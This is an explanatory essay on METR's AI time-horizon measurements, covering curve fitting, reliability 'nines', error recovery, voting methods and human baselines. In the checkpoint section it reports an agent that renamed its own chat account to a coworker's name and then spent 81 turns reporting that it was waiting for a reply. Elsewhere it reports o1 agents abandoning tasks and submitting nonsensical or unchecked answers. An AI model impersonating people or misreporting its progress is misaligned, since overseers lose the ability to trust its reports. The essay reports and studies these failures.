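METR fits one curve, with two adjustable numbers, to all of a model's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it, rather than running a stricter test for the 80% horizon. A model's results on the hardest tasks can therefore change its 80% horizon. In its note on limits, METR explains that if a model gets better at tasks so long that it solves only about 20% of them, its 80% horizon can fall. The curve has to flatten to fit the new successes, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length. In the same note, METR calls the 80% reading "kind of an afterthought".

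Failures on very easy tasks also distort both readings. The curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that take people a few seconds or minutes, yet even strong models occasionally fail them. Because a steep curve makes such failures extremely unlikely, the fitting procedure flattens the curve to account for them. Readers of the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon* suspected this when they compared models. Grok 4, which had an unusually wide gap between its two horizons, had failed tasks that take people two seconds and two minutes.

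In March 2026, a researcher at METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon was now less than four and a half times the 80% horizon, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. The widening gap between the two horizons in METR's published figures may therefore come more from the shape of the curve than from models becoming less reliable.

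The researcher had looked for problems of this kind after METR found a mistake in its calculations. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made every curve too flat, and removing it on 3 March cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The researcher then tried eleven other reasonable ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, some dropped the formula and averaged results over tasks of similar length, and one used survival analysis, treating a failure like a death. For recent models, the alternatives cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the resulting estimates still fell within METR's wide confidence intervals.

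To compare the curves, the researcher left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. A curve that gave every model the same slope predicted best. If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The two then double at the same speed, and a forecaster learns nothing more from the 80% figure than from the 50% figure.

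Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

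The first three 80% horizons in the table above, 15, 25 and 27 minutes, all fall in this flat stretch. If a model succeeds about as often on three-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change its 80% horizon a lot. The two-minute difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore no evidence about which was more reliable. An 80% horizon of, say, 20 minutes would have been a poor milestone, because its date would have depended largely on chance.

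### Too few long tasks

The most common technical criticism is that METR has too few tasks of the lengths that matter most. One reader in the LessWrong discussion counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the suite METR used during 2025, although most of that year's progress took place in that range. Many of the two-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity exercises, so a company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on similar exercises.

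METR largely agrees. The researcher who did the March reanalysis thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of these in every attempt, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the researcher suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 was just unusually good at this type of work.

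This makes it hard to say when some milestones arrived. For example, METR's best estimate implies that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a milestone defined as a 50% horizon of eight hours in February 2026. But the lower end of the confidence interval is 5.3 hours, and the estimate without the public tasks is also under eight hours.

The human times are uncertain too. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to the March reanalysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the researcher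 couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR's main reply is that these errors matter less for the trend than for any single model's horizon. If every human time were twice its true length, every horizon would also double, and the trend line would shift up without becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

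A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace, so forecasters can tolerate even a large error of this kind. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a related problem, that stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

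### Tasks unlike real work

The other main criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people endlessly reposting METR's chart, often implying that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR has not claimed this and warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of the tasks matters. They scored the longer tasks from 0 to 16 for messiness, with a point for each feature such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each point lowered success rates by roughly 8%, but models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. METR's defence of the trend therefore depends on the claim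 that messiness shortens time horizons but does not slow their growth.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave a small number of real repairs from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If this holds generally, a 12-hour horizon measured against newcomers would be between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for people who know the project. A milestone that refers to "a day of human work" therefore needs to specify which workers are meant.

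Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price doesn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it, though longer jobs should usually pay more. METR writes in its note on limits that the reason is still unknown.

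Automatic scoring may also overstate the models' abilities. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result, so they could train on any task that METR can score automatically. The November update added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

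Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes the growth rate. Naam compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with estimates of the same models' METR horizons. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks and the METR-style figures were converted from other benchmark scores, not measured directly. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is little evidence, but METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks used models from 2023 and 2024, so it can't rule out that results on the two kinds of task have since diverged.

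## How errors add up over long tasks

METR's curves show how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a long task has many steps and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. An AI that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

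To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, the AI would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, which allows one mistake in 10,000 steps. For a 1,000-step job, the limit would be one mistake in 100,000 steps.

Small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. An AI that gets 80% of steps right has an even chance of completing about three in a row without an error. That rises to seven steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that benchmarks of short questions understate progress, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on them but lets a model complete ten times as many steps. It also found that the accuracy of real models changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a starting point.

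### A half-life for AI agents

Few real tasks divide into equal steps that anyone could count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by using minutes of human working time instead. In this model, an AI has the same chance of failing during every minute of work that a task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

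where *h* is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so Ord calls *h* the AI's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An AI with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six AI agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord considered the half-life model the more natural starting assumption because it has one adjustable number for each AI, while METR's has two. The half-life model implies that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 25% as long, which is close given the noise in the data. But Ord did not formally test the fit, and later models are further from the prediction.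 GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon and Claude Opus 4.6's was 7%, although METR's March reanalysis suggests that METR's curve exaggerates this gap.

People's results didn't fit a constant failure rate as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 90 minutes, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% success rate (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip). Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possibility is that the results mix strong and weak workers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

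### A failure rate that changes during the task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after reading an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It adds a shape number, *s*, to the half-life formula:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)ˢ)

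The failure rate is constant if *s* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *s* is below 1, and rises if *s* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *s* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37.

A lower *s* makes success rates fall more gradually with task length. Suppose a half-life AI, a typical AI in Hamilton's analysis and a person all have a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the formula gives them success rates of 9%, 23% and 33% respectively. On a ten-minute task the order reverses, with rates of 95%, 87% and 77%. Hamilton's result therefore means that typical AIs do better on long tasks than a half-life AI would, but are less able to do short tasks very reliably.

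Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't show that an AI becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. An AI might rarely fail once it has understood the task, but averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an AI has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 41% at four hours would imply 17% at eight. Success falls more slowly than that because the AI has already failed most of the hard tasks by four hours, so nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

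Repeated attempts can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds, because both involve two hours of work. For the strongest models in METR's data, Zhao found that two attempts both succeeded about as often as one attempt at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task.

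The evidence that the failure rate rises during a task is mixed. In METR's original data, a rising rate appeared for all five of the strongest models. In the January 2026 data, it appeared for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. Zhao also has to assume that attempts are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues. Another explanation for the pattern is that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. The safer conclusion is that METR's data provide no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task.

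Other models share GPT-5's tendency to succeed or fail at the same tasks every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that a METR-style curve predicts from task length, the figure would have been about 60%.

### How much the choice of curve matters

The curves are similar near 50% success but differ at high reliability. The table extends each curve from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. METR's curve also uses GPT-5's published 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and the Weibull curve passes through the same two points, which requires an *s* of 0.67.

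| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 min | 21 min | 2 min | 12 sec | 9% |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 min | 9 min | 29 sec | 2 sec | 26% |
| Weibull curve | 25 min | 8 min | 14 sec | under 1 sec | 20% |

With a constant rate, the 99% horizon is four times as long as with METR's curve and eight times as long as with the Weibull curve. Ord reports a larger gap between METR's curve and the Weibull curve when they don't have to share an 80% horizon, with the Weibull curve's 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

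The data don't show which curve is right. METR's curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but METR found in March that the two curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible beforehand, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR has reported, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while METR's curve with Claude Opus 4.6's slope gives 16 seconds. A forecaster who requires 99% reliability can therefore get horizons that differ about 90-fold, depending on the curve.

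### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If an AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the AI completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. If it repairs 30% of its mistakes, it completes the task only about half the time.

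Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often agents recover from mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs by many models on software, computer-terminal and biology tasks, and had people mark the first mistake in each. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

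Mistakes also came in clusters. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If an AI got 1% of steps wrong and its mistakes came in runs of ten, a new run would start only about once in 1,000 steps, rather than once in 100, and the AI would get through 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. But once a run starts, the AI has trouble getting out of it.

Whether agents recovered from errors depended more on the task and on feedback from the environment than on the software that ran them. Programming agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because crashes and failed tests revealed the problem. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

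An agent that notices its earlier mistake may still fail to repair it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six computer-use agents resume their own failed runs partway through, without warning them that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized the earlier error in at most 44% of runs, and the other five agents in fewer than 33%. Agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs where they recognized the error and 12.2% of runs where they didn't. They often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

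Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The tasks where agents recover from every error may be easier, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of recovery itself.

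### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state that an AI can return to after a mistake. Suppose an AI gets 99% of steps right on a 100-step job, and a perfect test at the end shows whether the job succeeded. If the AI starts over after each failure, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If the test runs after every ten steps and the AI redoes only the failed block, the average falls to 111 steps. For a 1,000-step job, the AI would need about 23 million steps on average without checkpoints and about 1,100 with them.

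Real failures are harder to undo. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to find where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Returning to a checkpoint would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy, and the agents would probably have repeated it after going back.

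Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo changes the AI has made outside its own records. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

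An AI can also lose track of where it is in a job. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a model that had to keep a running count through a long, easy task. Once the count was wrong, the model carried the wrong number forward. When the researchers wrote the exact count before every message, the counting errors disappeared, but the effect of a single reminder didn't reliably last. An AI working alone would need another dependable source for the correct count.

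### A vote at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into tiny steps and used voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The reasoning models of 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs, but their success rates collapsed with more.

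The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each copy saw the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next copy. No copy had to read a long history, so confusion couldn't build up from step to step.

For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw away any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. If a model gets a move right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

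1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer is accepted about once in a billion moves. The system then has a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 mistakes. In the actual run, it made every move correctly.

The method needed at least three answers for each move, more than three million in all, and almost all the cost came from the first three rounds. Very few moves needed many more, though one took 18. The cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the job. By the same formula, a model this accurate would need a lead of four for a 95% chance of completing a billion steps. A model that got one answer in ten wrong would need a lead of eight for the million-step puzzle, at about ten answers a move. Giving each copy several moves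 at a time would make the cost grow exponentially, because long sequences of moves would rarely match exactly.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers knew the steps in advance and could easily compare two answers. They supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, which a short computer program could also have done.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the AI keeps making on the same step, though such mistakes were rare in the puzzle. In a trial of 10,000 moves with two attempts at each, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. But when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. A real job may contain a few steps that the AI gets wrong nearly every time, and one such step is enough to ruin the job.

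### Does each extra nine take as long as the last?

Going from 90% to 99% reliability, or from 99% to 99.9%, adds a "nine" and cuts failures tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that each nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014, he had a perfect ride through Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was nearly ready. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, and he thought there were more to go. If he is right, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first stage. Karpathy expects the same of serious software, where one mistake could leak the personal details of millions of people.

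The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that much of the work on self-driving went into teaching cars to recognize their surroundings, an ability current AI models already have. He added that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy questioned how much models can do without extra work but agreed that software spreads much more easily than anything physical.

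The strongest reply is that each extra nine of reliability does take equal work, but less time than Ord estimated. In the half-life model, adding a nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which requires a half-life ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months and calculated that each nine would take two years. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons grow tenfold a year, which in Ord's model means a nine every year. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same result.

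This reply depends on the shape of the curve at reliability levels that nobody has measured. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. On METR's curve, one more nine of reliability requires about four doublings of the time horizon with GPT-5's slope and more than six with Claude Opus 4.6's. At the November pace, those would take 15 and 23 months respectively. According to the forum post, that pace could slow within about a year if growth comes from scaling up reinforcement learning.

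Voting can add nines without a better model. In the Hanoi puzzle, collecting three times as many answers reduced the expected error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, adding six nines. But voting would not help a car that misreads an unusual junction every time, and Karpathy describes the slow part of self-driving as finding and patching many separate pockets of bad behaviour. When METR repeats a task, the attempts often all succeed or all fail, which suggests that many failures of current AI agents also happen on every attempt.

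## Human error rates as the standard

Human workers rarely reach 99.9% reliability either, so some milestone definitions ask only that an AI be "as reliable as a person". The threshold then comes from measuring people, and nobody has to guess how reliable an AI must be for a given job. But tests of AI agents seldom include people, according to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other AI agents for business tasks. Cost is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

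### What has to match

A person's error rate depends on the conditions. A programmer will get more repairs wrong with an hour for each than with a day, and more in a stranger's code than in her own. A fair comparison between a person and an AI system needs the same tasks, similar time and tools, and the same background knowledge for both. The person also needs a good reason to try, and the testers have to count both sides' failures by the same rule.

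*AppSci-Bench* comes fairly close. Two people who had not written the tasks attempted each one separately. Like the agent, they could question a simulated business customer and use the task's development environment, and the same procedure scored their work. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The human baseline is therefore a person with an AI, which suits a company whose staff already work that way but not a milestone about unaided human ability.

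The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks. But the stronger person's score is the better of two attempts, while the agent's is an average of three, so the agent would trail on most tasks even if they were equally good. The agent's average also excludes failed builds, while the human scores include every attempt.

Baselines taken from existing records have other problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. It took the five fastest recorded solutions to each problem as the human time, which understates how long each task would take a typical solver. The problems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, so some of the solvers may have used AI.

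Background knowledge can matter more than skill. METR ran a small experiment on repairs to its own software, in which one fault took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's repair still needed changes before METR could use it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers who include a human baseline to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. According to the standard, testers can underrate people by giving them too little time, poor tools or no reward for doing well, just as they can underrate a model by prompting it badly. A lack of reward is easier to overlook than the other two.

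The rule for counting failures can favour the AI. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Employers judge their staff's work as a whole, so an AI that matches staff only on automatically scored tests has met an easier standard.

### METR's data on people

METR's time horizons depend on human working times, so METR has some of the data that a human standard requires. It recorded its contractors' screens to catch anyone using forbidden AI tools. But it has little data per task. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts at a typical task in the current suite, and for 29% of the tasks METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement.

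For the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues took human completion times from 286 successful attempts. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the human success rate was either 51% or 63%, depending on which attempts are counted.

METR distrusts both figures as measures of human ability, mainly because it paid people bonuses for success and speed, so someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and starting another. Some people lacked the expertise for their task. Others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. An AI doesn't fail for those reasons, which is partly why Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of the task lengths.

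Researchers who fitted METR's usual curve to people got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They had expected about eight hours, since METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task and a person given eight hours should be able to do eight-hour tasks. They call the result artificially low.

The scoring of some tasks also guaranteed a high failure rate. In RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning tasks in METR's suite, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours, so a typical expert would miss it about half the time.

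### Where the human and AI curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes the human-relative horizon, the task length at which a model's fitted success curve crosses that of human contractors. The contractors' curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56. GPT-5's curve in this fit has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, so GPT-5 does better than the contractors on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

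| Task length | METR's contractors | Stronger people (hypothetical) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| 4 hours 29 minutes | 36% | 62% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 7% | 30% | 3% |

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. On tasks of that length, GPT-5 and the contractors both succeed only 36% of the time.

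The post puts human success on one-month tasks at about 3%. The curve gives that figure only if a month means 720 hours, counting nights and weekends; counting only working hours gives about 7%. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR paid nobody for more than eight hours on one task. A typical contractor would have run out of paid time halfway through a 16-hour task.

If *h* and *b* are the AI's 50% horizon and slope, and *g* and *c* are the people's, the curves cross at the length *t* for which

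log *t* = (*b* log *h* − *c* log *g*) / (*b* − *c*)

The denominator is the difference between the slopes. When the curves are almost parallel, this difference is small, so a slight improvement in the AI moves the crossing a long way. With GPT-5's slope, doubling the 50% horizon multiplies the human-relative horizon by 2^(0.84/0.28) = 8.

The post found that, across models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025), the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months. If these trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030. The gap of about four years arises mostly because the human-relative standard requires only a very low success rate on month-long tasks.

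These dates also seem to assume the 720-hour month. With METR's 167-hour working month, the same trends would give about August 2026 and September 2029. The gap has shrunk since the post appeared, because the 50% horizon has been doubling faster than every 6.8 months.

### How much depends on the people chosen

Claude Opus 4.5's results came out as the author was finishing the analysis. The model's slope almost equalled the contractors', and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking the number literally. It means in practice that Claude Opus 4.5's fitted success rate was above the contractors' at every task length METR had tested.

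In the post's next scenario, better-motivated people succeed on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, as in the third column of the table. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though the model is the same.

The post's forecasts for AI overtaking people at every task length look steadier:

| Assumed human success on 16-hour tasks | AI overtakes people at every length |
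|---|---|
| 22% (METR's contractors) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

The dates stay close together partly because the author fitted a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. An exponential curve has no such date, so on an exponential trend AI would never overtake people at every task length. A statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola, but it left out the two oldest models, and the author cautions that the result is sensitive to which models are included. Extending the trend in the models' slopes gives a date of around 2029, though this method is noisier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly found that four reasonable curves fit the newer data in METR's own trend equally well but give very different forecasts.

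The crossing point also depends on the slope, which is hard to estimate precisely from METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6's published horizons imply a slope of 0.53, flatter than the contractors', so by the formula the model beats them at every length. When METR's March reanalysis counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the implied slope rose to about 0.9. The two curves would then cross near 100 hours. Improving the model's record therefore makes its human-relative horizon limited instead of unlimited, although this calculation compares a model measured on METR's 2026 suite with people measured on the 2025 suite.

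These problems weaken the post's numbers more than its argument for the measure. The tasks METR would need to extend its trend to a month might be more like proving a hard theorem than completing a lot of routine work. If most experts would fail such tasks, it is odd to require a "human-level" AI to succeed at 50% of them. Opponents can accept this and still say that METR's contractors are the wrong people to compare with. Only paying people properly to attempt long tasks could show whether a stronger baseline would look like the 50% row or the 80% row.

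A single person may be the wrong comparison for very long tasks. Cotra observes that few tasks are naturally a year long, because companies split big projects into pieces for different people. A colleague of hers at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Team members also review each other's work, so a team's success rate on a month-long project is presumably far above 7%, and an AI that matched one unassisted contractor would fall well short of it.

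### Counting failed human attempts

Failed attempts also affect ordinary time horizons. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in an hour and another gives up after four. METR would record the task's length as one hour. But the second attempt suggests that the task would have taken that person more than four hours. METR averages times with the geometric mean, so including this attempt would make the length at least two hours, which would lengthen the horizon of any AI that can do the task.

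ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, also accounts for failed attempts, and doing so raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That increase equals one to two months of progress at METR's November pace. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

METR had expected a change in this direction. In its note on limits, it explains that counting a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer would increase task lengths, but that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If someone quit after four hours out of boredom, the attempt is weak evidence that the task is hard, and the reanalysis gives it too much weight. METR's own rule is too generous to people, because it drops failures that did come from difficulty. The true adjustment probably lies between zero and the reanalysis's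 figures.

Other choices about how to time people matter about as much. Using the arithmetic mean of the times for successful attempts, instead of the geometric mean, would raise the average by about 25%. Timing the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would give shorter times.

### When equal rates hide different errors

Even if the conditions match and the AI and the programmers both make bad repairs 10% of the time, the company may be better or worse off with the AI, depending on what the bad repairs are like.

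Many of METR's contractors failed by giving up, and a manager who knows that a worker has given up can pass the job to someone else. An AI agent usually submits something even when it fails. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, they found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task partway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. A success rate counts both kinds of failure the same. METR also expects failures to become more complicated as time horizons lengthen, so an AI that needs help half as often may need more human work each time.

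Copies of one model also share their mistakes. If one programmer writes a repair and another reviews it, and each independently misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both. If two copies of a model miss exactly the same faults, the second copy catches nothing and 10% get through. Kwa and colleagues found that different models' successes had an average correlation of 0.40 across tasks, even after allowing for task length. If failures in this example were equally correlated, two different models would both miss 4.6% of faults, almost five times the rate for the two programmers.

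Accurate confidence matters when a company can check only some of the work. If a programmer marks 15 of every 100 repairs as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten bad ones, checking those 15 leaves two bad repairs in the software. With an AI that has the same error rate but is equally sure of every repair, the company would have to check 80 at random to catch eight bad ones on average. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which some of the newest models judged their own success worse than older ones did, suggest that this difference exists for some kinds of work.

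Repeating the same mistakes can also be an advantage for an AI, because a developer who finds one can correct it in every copy, while each human programmer has to learn to avoid it separately.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is one of the few jobs in which researchers can compare AI and human error rates on roughly equal terms. AI systems and people drive on the same streets, people have driven billions of miles there, and the police record many of the mistakes.

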